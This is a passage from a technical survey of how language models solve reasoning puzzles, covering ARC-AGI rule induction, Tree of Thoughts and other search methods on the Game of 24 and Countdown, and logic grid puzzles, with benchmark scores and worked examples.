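$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^{\top} x)$$

The bracket measures how much the new input *x* overlaps with each earlier input, and the prediction is the sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by that overlap. Simplified transformers trained on many small regression problems came to make nearly the same predictions as this formula.

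The formula fails on the mirror puzzle when applied to whole grids. The test grid overlaps only with the first demonstration, so the prediction is a scaled copy of that demonstration's output. More steps would only blend the two output grids, and both have a blank bottom row, so 8 8 0 could never appear. If the linear model treated each row as a separate example, it would learn the mirror exactly after enough steps, because the rows 5 0 0, 0 4 0 and 0 0 2 cover all three positions. The gradient-descent account therefore predicts success on a new rule only if the model has already learned a suitable way to represent the grids.

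The evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent comes mostly from small networks trained on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the order of demonstrations affects real language models, whereas a gradient step that uses all the demonstrations at once would give the same result in any order. Real models also sometimes do nearly as well when the demonstrations are wrongly labeled, which fits better with the idea that they are recognizing a familiar task.

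A model may recognize a familiar rule or learn a new one, depending on its training. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of regression problems. Models that had seen few different problems treated every new one as a mixture of the old ones, while models that had seen enough of them solved new problems about as well as the best general method. The new problems were still linear, like those in training, so this doesn't show that a model could infer arbitrary rules.

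### Proposing a rule and applying it

A wrong output grid doesn't show whether a model inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separated inferring a rule from applying it. They had GPT-4 propose up to five rules for a set of demonstrations, and a program applied each rule to the same demonstrations. GPT-4 then revised the best rule based on where it had failed, for up to three rounds in all.

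One study tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, including MiniSCAN, where the solver learns to translate made-up words, and MiniARC, which uses 5 by 5 grids. On MiniSCAN, accuracy rose from about 62% with direct answering to 93% with rule revision. On MiniARC, it fell from about 33% to 19%. GPT-4 could evidently produce some correct grids without stating a rule that worked as a program, perhaps because spatial rules are hard to put into words and some were translated incorrectly into code.

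The researchers also had GPT-4 apply its own rules in place of the program. It often got the wrong answer even when the rule was correct. A few incorrect demonstrations also made its proposed rules much worse, while people handled such errors better. The title refers to how the model was very good at proposing rules yet didn't use them as a person would.

*Hypothesis Search* (2023), by Ruocheng Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, applied a similar division to 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English for each puzzle, condensed them to eight, and turned each one into Python programs. The system ran the programs on the demonstrations and kept one that reproduced every output. This solved 30% of the puzzles, compared with 17% for direct answering. The score rose only to 33% when a person picked the right rule from the 64 suggestions. Most failures therefore occurred because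 GPT-4 either did not suggest a correct rule or did not write a program that carried it out.

Both methods check a rule by running it on the demonstrations, which a coin or letter puzzle doesn't allow. In the mirror puzzle, a solver that had chosen sliding as the rule would find its mistake at the second demonstration, before it attempted the test grid. This check makes it worthwhile to generate many candidate rules.

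### From 5% to 95.8%

Few-shot prompting with direct answers hardly worked on ARC-AGI-1. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt scored much higher with GPT-4o in June 2024. He gave it worked examples of other ARC puzzles with detailed reasoning and had it write and revise thousands of programs for each new puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists his result as 43%, at a cost of $40,000.

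In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but not on the test puzzles. ARC Prize later estimated that the six-sample run cost about $200 a puzzle. By the following summer, GPT-5 had reached 65.7% for $0.51 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

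ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles more often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. Models without a long chain of thought scored around 0%, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Result from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
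|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answering | 2024–25 | 5% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | mid-2025 | about 68% | about 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 80.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The scores for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists several other models at the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that set no longer separates the leading models. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 cost between $2 and $4 a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Opus 4.5 more than doubled Grok 4's score at $2.20 a puzzle. A system by the company Poetiq, which had a model repeatedly revise its answers, reached 54% but cost $30 a puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model cost slightly more than earlier leaders with similar scores.

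These figures leave out systems that update a model's weights while solving the test puzzles. For example, Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the demonstrations of all the puzzles, including those in the evaluation set, with only the test answers hidden. Many contest entries also retrain their models this way. The winning entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes that year's progress partly to adaptation during the test. Such results are progress on ARC, but a system that retrains itself doesn't show how much the prompt alone can do.

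### Exploring instead of reading examples

The person who writes an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle chooses demonstrations that determine the rule. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, has no demonstrations. It consists of small games without instructions or any stated rules or goal. The player must gather its own evidence by taking actions and seeing how a 64-by-64 grid changes. From this it has to work out both how the game works and what counts as winning.

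The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player uses with the number used by people playing the game for the first time. At launch, people could complete every game, while the best AI models scored 0.26%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. A model that is good at inferring rules from examples may still explore poorly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

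Scores and costs depend heavily on what information a model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. With the standard version, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7% for $26,098. With a version that also kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%, for $18,817. Keeping the earlier reasoning saved money because the model didn't have to repeat it. The gap between the two versions remains for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal reports at 70.3% with the standard software.

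### Rule induction or heavy search

The high scores have not settled whether models infer the rules or find answers by trying huge numbers of possibilities. According to the organizers' technical report on the 2024 contest, entries from 2020 had together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through simple programs. Greenblatt's thousands of programs and o3's 1,024 samples also suggest search. Critics made a similar complaint about Poetiq, whose later system had GPT-5.2 write, run and repair code for each puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* quotes an observer who doubted that the method would transfer to other problems. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialized but the system used to build it is general.

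Defenders of search can answer that inferring a rule consists of looking for a short program that explains the examples. Case and Danger take this view in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, and they built a solver with no neural network to test it. The solver looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Search with a preference for simplicity can therefore infer some rules, but it falls far short of language models, which now score above 90% on the same kind of puzzle. Language models probably do better because they propose better candidates, although a long chain of thought can also contain much trial and error.

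ARC-AGI-3 penalizes brute force because every action counts against the score. When the software kept Astra's earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more than people even when they won. Its notes recorded objects, controls and rules in a compact shorthand, which it used to plan several moves ahead. This is good evidence that it worked out how the games behave. It could still try out plans in its reasoning without using actions, but it needed a roughly correct rule for that search to help.

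Familiarity with this kind of puzzle could also explain part of the rise. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colors in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colors or ARC. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. When Opus 5 set its record, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that critics saw its smaller gains on a private set of puzzles as a sign of training aimed at ARC-like games. The ARC Prize team credited stronger logical reasoning. The two explanations are compatible. On the Bayesian account, training on many similar rules would make a new combination of them easier to infer.

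The most direct evidence comes from asking models for the rule as well as the grid. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with simpler ARC-style puzzles that each test one concept. When the grids were given as text, the best models, including o3, matched people's accuracy on the output grids. But the models' stated rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did, and frequently relied on surface details such as the numbers that stand for colors. Some correct grids therefore came from rules that happened to work on the test case but would fail on others.

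## The Game of 24 and searching among steps

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. Unlike in an ARC puzzle, the rules are known from the start and every step is simple arithmetic. The hard part is choosing the steps, because most of them don't lead to 24.

In the Game of 24, a player given 4, 9, 10 and 13 can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has done the arithmetic correctly but is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A person who noticed this would go back and try something else. Every demonstration in an ordinary few-shot chain-of-thought prompt goes straight to the solution, so the prompt gives the model no example of going back.

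The possible steps form a tree. The first step combines two of the four numbers using one of four operations. Since there are six ways to pick the two numbers, there are 24 possible first steps. Each leaves three numbers and 12 possible second steps, each of which is followed by four possible last steps. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) multiplies these to get 1,152 paths for Countdown, the same game with a target that varies from puzzle to puzzle.

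### How Tree of Thoughts works

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains on this puzzle had already failed after the first step. Their method places the model inside a search program, which keeps several partial solutions at once. Each partial solution, or state, consists of the steps so far and the numbers left. For the Game of 24, the program goes through the following cycle three times:

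1. It gives the model the numbers left in each state and asks for possible next steps. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, these might include both 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 + 9 = 13.
2. It asks the model whether the numbers left after each proposed step can still reach 24. The model answers "sure", "likely" or "impossible", and the program combines three such ratings for each state.
3. It keeps the *b* states with the best ratings and drops the others.

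If *S′* is the set of states that the proposals lead to and *V*(*s*) is the combined rating of state *s*, the program keeps

$$S = \arg\max_{T \subseteq S',\; |T| = b} \; \sum_{s \in T} V(s)$$

*Fleet of Agents* (2024) reproduces the rating prompt, which is itself a few-shot prompt. One of its demonstrations reaches 24 by adding 4, 9 and 11. Others contain no solution but include a comment that the numbers are in a reasonable range. A rating therefore combines a quick attempt at the rest of the puzzle with a guess about how promising the numbers look.

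Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. *Everything of Thoughts* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared the same methods on 137 puzzles of all difficulties and counted the calls to the model.

| Method (GPT-4) | Yao and colleagues, 100 puzzles | Ding and colleagues, 137 puzzles | Calls per puzzle (Ding and colleagues) |
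|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, direct | 7.3% | 10.2% | 1 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 4.0% | 4.4% | 1 |
| Self-consistency | 9.0% (100 chains) | 4.4% (10 chains) | 10 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state | 45% | 34.3% | 23.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 3 states | not tested | 60.6% | 39.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states | 74% | not tested | not tested |

Writing out steps did not help in the Game of 24, and voting helped little. In 49% of Yao and colleagues' puzzles, at least one of the 100 chains was correct, but the correct answer rarely got the most votes. Ding and colleagues' test of voting is uninformative because they had the model always choose its most probable token, which makes the ten chains practically identical.

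The number of model calls for the five-state version depends on the counting method. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) report 109 calls per puzzle in *Algorithm of Thoughts*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 states with four model outputs each, one to propose the state and three to rate it.

For mini crosswords, which have ten clues and a 5-by-5 grid, Yao and colleagues used a search that can backtrack. The program fills in the most promising word and asks the model whether the remaining clues still have possible answers. If one looks impossible, the program removes the last word and tries another. On 20 crosswords, the search got 60% of the words right and completed four grids, while direct answering got 14% of the words right. Without backtracking, the search got only 20% of the words right, because a wrong word stayed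 in the grid and led to errors in the words that crossed it.

### Comparing methods at the same cost

A method that calls the model a hundred times should do better than one that calls it once. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared several prompting methods under the same compute budget, measured in calls and in tokens. On most tasks, self-consistency matched or beat more elaborate methods.

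The Game of 24 was an exception, at least with GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of Yao and colleagues' 100 puzzles, while a vote among 100 chains of thought solved 17%. The vote stopped improving early, so sampling more chains would not have closed the gap. Even choosing the best of the 100 chains for each puzzle would have solved only 56%.

The results for the weaker GPT-3.5 depend on the measure. Wang, Jain and colleagues describe Tree of Thoughts as far behind simple sampling, and its attempts did include a correct answer for fewer puzzles (35% against 46%). But when only a single final answer counted, Tree of Thoughts was right 25% of the time, compared with 4% for the vote.

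A larger token budget doesn't always help a tree search either. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) examined a method that saves tokens by merging similar branches. The method used about 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000, because it had permanently discarded the branches it could have explored next.

### Graphs and trained guides

*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) lets the program merge partial solutions as well as extend them. This suits sorting, where a model can sort pieces of a list separately and then combine them. Besta and colleagues report 62% better sorting than with Tree of Thoughts, at more than 31% lower cost. On the Game of 24, however, Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved only 10.9% of puzzles with this method, using seven calls per puzzle. Merging probably helps little there, because two branches use the same four numbers in different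 ways and can't both be part of one solution.

Graph of Thoughts and Tree of Thoughts need no training beyond the language model's own. Ding and colleagues' Everything of Thoughts adds a small network with about a million weights, trained on 1,225 other Game of 24 puzzles. The network guides a search for a solution, and the program puts the resulting steps into a prompt for the language model to check. If the model finds a mistake, the search resumes from the step before it. With up to three such revisions, GPT-4 solved 85.4% of the puzzles in fewer than two calls each.

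The trained search solved 62.8% without a language model, slightly more than Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also did better than GPT-4 as the checker, at 90.5%, so the result depends much more on the outside component than on the strength of the language model.

Ding and colleagues also tested both methods on two puzzles that take more steps. Tree of Thoughts solved 13.4% of sliding-tile puzzles and 19.6% of 2-by-2 Rubik's cubes, compared with 95.8% and 83.6% for Everything of Thoughts. The Game of 24 may be unusually well suited to a search that keeps only a few states. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that a standard planning technique could prune an average of 88.2% of the game's states.

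### Does the program do the work?

A short program can solve every Game of 24 puzzle without a language model by trying all the paths. In Tree of Thoughts, human-written code divides the puzzle into three steps, stores the states and selects which to keep. One could therefore credit the success to this code rather than to any ability the prompt elicited from the model.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, provide evidence for this view. They gave GPT-4 the same 100 puzzles, and it solved 5% in one attempt. When they asked the same question up to 25 times and had a program accept any correct expression, the score rose to 42%, without a tree or any feedback. When GPT-4 judged its own answers instead, over up to 15 rounds, the score fell to 3%. They conclude that the model is mainly a source of ideas and that an exact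 checker should judge them.

When GPT-4 judged expressions, it accepted 79% of the correct ones and only 10% of the incorrect ones. But if 5 expressions in 100 are correct, it will accept about 4 of those and about 10 of the other 95, so most of the expressions it accepts will be wrong.

Wang, Jain and colleagues tested the objection more directly by keeping the search program the same and changing who proposed and rated the steps:

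| Proposes steps | Rates states | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | 0% |

The differences among these scores show that the results depended on the model as well as the search program. With random ratings, the search never chose a correct final answer, and it had one anywhere among its attempts for only 4% of the puzzles. The model's judgments were therefore essential, although GPT-3.5's were nearly as useful as GPT-4's. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 made a much larger difference for the proposals. GPT-4 has a poor record in checking its own answers, but its ratings may help here because a mistaken "sure" takes up only one of five places in the search. In Stechly and colleagues' loop, one mistaken acceptance ended the attempt.

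The objection still applies to methods that leave more of the work to code. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports solving all 95 puzzles in its test set. Its model works forward from the four numbers and backward from 24, and a program finds where the two sets of steps meet without calling the model again.

### Searching within one chain

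Sel and colleagues removed the search program and used demonstrations that show the search, including its dead ends. One demonstration, for 8, 6, 4 and 4, includes an abandoned attempt using 4 − 4 before it reaches the solution 8 − 6 = 2, 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. With five such demonstrations, GPT-4 solved 71% of the 100 puzzles, using a single call for each. It also visited fewer states than the systematic search that the demonstrations imitated, presumably because it chose promising first steps.

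On mini crosswords, this approach got 52% of the words right in two calls. Yao and colleagues reported 60% for Tree of Thoughts, but Sel and colleagues list it at 46.5%.

The weaker GPT-3.5 couldn't follow these demonstrations and solved 3% of the puzzles with them, the same as with ordinary chains. Sel and colleagues then trained it on 900 examples, which raised its score to 12% when the examples were ordinary chains and to 63% when they included the search. So a model can learn to search in its own text, but it learns this poorly from examples that contain only successful steps.

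Reasoning models search this way without demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* compares one long chain with many short ones on the AIME mathematics exam. A vote among 64 chains raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 averaged 79.8% with a single chain. R1's chains could still get stuck on a wrong approach, and voting among several of them raised its score to 86.7%.

Researchers now often study this kind of search with Countdown. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 have to make 10. Slightly simplified, the chain runs as follows:

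```
2 × 5 = 10    left: 3, 10
    3 + 10 = 13    no
    10 − 3 = 7     no
Back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6     left: 5, 6
    5 + 6 = 11     no
    6 − 5 = 1      no
Back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5     left: 5, 5
    5 + 5 = 10     solved
```

The first step already produces 10, but it leaves the 3 unused.

Countdown also makes contamination less likely. All 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles are on a public website, so they could all be in a recent model's training data. Countdown with six numbers has about 12 million solvable puzzles, according to *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), and its upper limit on the number of states to search is more than 5,400 times the Game of 24's.

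Models that commit to each step as they write it do badly on larger versions of the puzzle. In *Breaking Diffusion* (2026), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Countdown solutions solved 7.4% of five-number puzzles. A model that writes a complete draft and can then revise any part of it solved 44.4%.

Backtracking within a chain, however, uses tokens on every dead end. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compared small models trained to backtrack with models trained to write only solutions, which made several independent attempts with the same total computation. The independent attempts did better on Countdown, while backtracking did better on Sudoku. The backtracking models improved considerably once reinforcement learning let them depart from the fixed search procedure they had been trained to copy, so copying it seems to have been part of the problem.

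By 2025 the Game of 24 was no longer a demanding test. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, found that methods based on language models still did poorly on newly generated Countdown puzzles, unlike on the Game of 24. Those results predate the strongest models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how well reasoning models do on Countdown now.

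## Logic grid puzzles

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which things go together, such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. A correct deduction only narrows down the possibilities, so the solver never has to take it back, whereas a correct step in the Game of 24 can lead to a dead end. The hard part is finding clues that combine and keeping track of everything they rule out, since one wrong entry can cause errors throughout the rest of the grid.

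Logic grid puzzles are also known as zebra puzzles or Einstein's puzzle. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) traces the name "zebra puzzle" to a 1962 puzzle that asked "Who owns the zebra?"

### Solving by elimination

In this made-up example, three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. Ana, Ben and Cleo each live in one of them. Each has a different pet (dog, fish or zebra) and a different drink (tea, milk or juice).

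1. The milk drinker lives in house 2.
2. Ana owns the dog.
3. Ben lives directly to the left of Ana.
4. Cleo drinks juice.
5. The tea drinker owns the fish.

Ana owns the dog, so she can't be the tea drinker, who owns the fish. She doesn't drink juice either, because Cleo does. That leaves milk, which puts Ana in house 2, Ben in house 1 and Cleo in house 3. Tea is the only drink left for Ben, so he owns the fish and Cleo owns the zebra.

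| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Pet | fish | dog | zebra |
| Drink | tea | milk | juice |

The first conclusion, that Ana drinks milk, depends on three clues, none of which mentions milk. Tests of language models usually require the whole table, and an answer with any wrong cell counts as wrong.

There are *N*! ways to distribute one attribute among *N* houses, so a puzzle with *M* attributes has

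$$(N!)^M$$

possible assignments. The example has three attributes, counting the people, and therefore 6³ = 216 assignments. Five houses with five attributes allow about 25 billion, and six of each allow about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A good solver doesn't try them all, but a larger grid usually takes more deductions.

### How accuracy falls with size

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on zebra puzzles of increasing size, and on multiplication and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from near-perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. Demonstrations with written steps improved the results, but this advantage also vanished as the problems grew.

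To test whether the models had lacked training on such puzzles, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 41,000 zebra puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new puzzles like those in its training but failed on more complex ones, even when the training examples included every step of the solution.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of computation from their training instead of learning a general procedure. A fragment is a result together with all the steps that lead to it. When a trained model got a test problem right, the fragments it needed had appeared in the training data much more often than when it got one wrong. This evidence comes from multiplication and the number-list problem, not from zebra puzzles. It is also a correlation, and a model that had learned a general but unreliable procedure might also do better on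 the parts that appeared most often in its training.

On zebra puzzles, models often wrote a correct entry after an incorrect step. In the example, this would be like deducing that Cleo owns the zebra because she drinks juice. The researchers take this as a sign of memorization, though in a small grid it could also be a lucky guess.

They also argue mathematically that errors must build up. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and returns from a wrong state to the right one with probability at most *c*. If *s<sub>n</sub>* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

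$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and over many steps this limit approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, accuracy on very long problems can't stay above about 9%. With a 9% chance of recovery, the limit is 90%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery is a rare accident, so their argument is weaker for a reasoning model that rereads the clues and corrects its table.

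Later results support both the fall with size and the value of longer reasoning. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues introduced ZebraLogic in 2025, a set of 1,000 puzzles ranging from two houses with two attributes to six of each. As Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, summarize their findings, a larger model stops helping beyond a certain complexity, and longer chains of thought help more. Skaisgiris and colleagues also ran the benchmark on several fairly small models. An ordinary version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights got these results by itself:

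| Possible assignments | Example | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 houses, 3 attributes | 99.4% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 4 houses, 4 attributes | 95.7% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 5 houses, 4 attributes | 55.0% |
| Over 10 billion | 5 houses, 5 attributes | 6.5% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, solved 88% of the puzzles with 1 million to 10 billion assignments, according to figures that Bruun and Smart cite. Part of its advantage over Qwen3 may come from the token limits, since Qwen3's answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, while Bruun and Smart allowed o3-mini up to 100,000. The reasoning version of Qwen3 solved none of the puzzles with more than a million assignments, probably because it ran out of tokens, though Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning confused it.

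With high reasoning effort, o3-mini solved 91.7% of all ZebraLogic puzzles and still led the official leaderboard on June 13, 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to their performance.

A model that scores high on ZebraLogic can do much worse on other puzzles of the same size. Bruun and Smart added irrelevant clues to their own puzzles, such as one stating that the handball player knows snails are molluscs. With five of these clues, o3-mini solved only 42% of puzzles with four houses and five attributes, compared with 88% on ZebraLogic. Bruun and Smart attribute the whole difference to the irrelevant clues, but removing them raised accuracy by only about 15 points. Their puzzles also use more kinds of clue, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

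### Where the written steps go wrong

*Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) classifies each sentence in models' chains of thought to find where the reasoning fails, since a wrong final table doesn't show which deduction was at fault. Its dataset, GridPuzzle, has 274 puzzles from a public website, with grids from 3 by 4 to 4 by 6. GPT-4 did best of the five models, but solved only 14 puzzles (5.1%) with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

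The researchers developed their error categories by reading 150 reasoning chains, then had GPT-4o label all 1,370. Its labels agreed with theirs on about 86% of the steps in a sample. They split each step into a premise and a conclusion and assessed whether each was right. Most steps restated clues or made correct deductions. The most common errors were wrong conclusions from correct premises, often because the model had not eliminated all the options it should have. Other errors came from invented clues, missing information or earlier mistakes.

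Correct deductions came mainly in the first half of a chain and errors in the second, so a mostly correct chain could still end in a wrong table. GPT-4's steps had an average correctness score of 0.59, though it solved only 5.1% of the puzzles. The score counts correctly rejecting a pairing as well as finding one. A random rejection among four options is right three-quarters of the time, so 0.59 isn't especially high.

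On 60 of the smallest puzzles, Tyagi and colleagues tried five prompting strategies, including planning first, self-correction and warnings about common errors. Only one did better than the plain prompt, and the improvement was slight.

A chain of thought can also contradict itself. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the model concludes that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its final answer. To prevent this, they had the model make one deduction at a time, while a program rejected any that contradicted an earlier one. The program also made further eliminations and identified the unfinished cell with the fewest options left for the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku solved 97% of 35 ZebraLogic puzzles with this method and none with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

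That zero is doubtful. Haiku solved two of the researchers' four easy puzzles when it answered directly but none when it wrote steps, and the researchers acknowledge that a fault in the software for reading answers affected some of their other comparisons. Their more useful finding is that hints about which cell to work on were enough for 100% accuracy in one test, while rejecting contradictions without hints led to 72%. Choosing the next deduction therefore seems to have been harder for the model than making it, although the program had already done some of the elimination behind each hint.

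Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, checked the deductions in reasoning models' long chains of thought after the models had written them. They used 21 other kinds of grid puzzle. GPT-5, the best of the four models they tested, solved 83.8% at the easiest level, 58.1% at the level the researchers call normal for people and 5.7% at the hardest.

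For a closer analysis, they used a puzzle called Tents, about placing tents next to trees, and three models with visible chains. Language models split each chain into separate claims and linked each claim to the earlier ones it relied on. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The result is a graph that shows which claims are true and which ones contribute to the solution. To measure how focused a chain is, Berdoz and colleagues defined its efficiency as

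$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

where |*V*| is the number of claims in the chain and |*C*\*| is the smallest number that would state the solution. To find *H*, they divide a unit of weight equally among the starting claims, let it flow along the links to later claims, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the weight spreads. Efficiency is near 1 if the weight is concentrated on a few claims, and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

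A chain's efficiency had almost no correlation with its length (−0.05). Longer chains mostly added checking around the solution rather than deductions that led to it. Chains that failed were less than half as efficient as those that succeeded, and their first mistake came earlier. The links between claims are less certain than the claims themselves. The researchers inspected 200 inferences by hand and found that their system had reconstructed 75.5% of them entirely correctly.

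Checks like these can also be part of training. DeepSeek's R1 learned from rewards for its final answers and their layout, but *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards individual steps. A solver checks whether each deduction follows from the clues and whether it adds anything to the earlier deductions. In the three-house puzzle, "Ana drinks milk" would earn a reward, but adding "Ben doesn't drink milk" would not, because that already follows from the rule that no two people share a drink. On ZebraLogic, this method raised small models' accuracy by up to 15 points over the best training method that rewarded only final answers.

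### Translating the puzzle for a solver

Instead of solving a puzzle, a model can translate it into a formal language and leave the solving to a program. Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, used answer set programming, in which a program states the possibilities and the constraints, and a solver finds every assignment that satisfies them. In their notation, clues 5 and 3 of the example would look roughly like this:

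```
P="fish" :- match(H,N,P,D), D="tea".
H1=H2-1  :- match(H1,N1,P1,D1), match(H2,N2,P2,D2),
            N1="Ben", N2="Ana".
```

The letters stand for house, name, pet and drink, and `:-` means "if". The first rule requires the pet to be a fish wherever the drink is tea. The second requires Ben's house number to be one less than Ana's.

The model writes the program in stages. It lists the people and objects, defines the relation between them, states the possible assignments and finally translates the clues. The prompt for each stage has two demonstrations, which show how to translate a puzzle rather than how to solve it. Ishay and colleagues tested the method on 100 puzzles:

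| Method | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2% | 21% |
| Few-shot | 3% | 7% |
| Translation and solver | 81% | 92% |

GPT-4 did three times better without demonstrations of solved puzzles than with them. Ishay and colleagues think this is because the two demonstrations contained only a puzzle and its solution, while the zero-shot prompt told GPT-4 to work step by step. The demonstrations may have led it to answer directly. Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where asking for steps helped much more than eight demonstrations that left them out. Ishay and colleagues didn't try demonstrations that show the elimination steps, so their result is evidence only against demonstrations without steps, and their own translation method depends on demonstrations.

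GPT-4's few translation mistakes came mostly from rephrasing complicated clues and from writing rules with the wrong meaning. GPT-3 wrote more rules with the wrong meaning. For example, it added 15 for "15 sq ft smaller". Its Sudoku program failed because it divided row and column numbers by three to find each 3-by-3 box, which works if the numbering starts at 0 but not at 1. After the researchers changed a demonstration to start at 0, the program was correct.

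*Logic-of-Thought* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) translates the rules of a puzzle separately from its starting position. The demonstrations for the rules can come from a different puzzle, so a model can use a translated Sudoku rule as a guide to translating the rules of Hitori, in which the player blacks out repeated numbers. With GPT-4o as the translator, the method solved all 200 puzzles in each of Sudoku, Hitori and Fillomino. It also solved them all with GPT-4o-mini, which solved none when it answered directly. In every failure that Li and colleagues examined, across these and other puzzles, the model had mistranslated the starting position.

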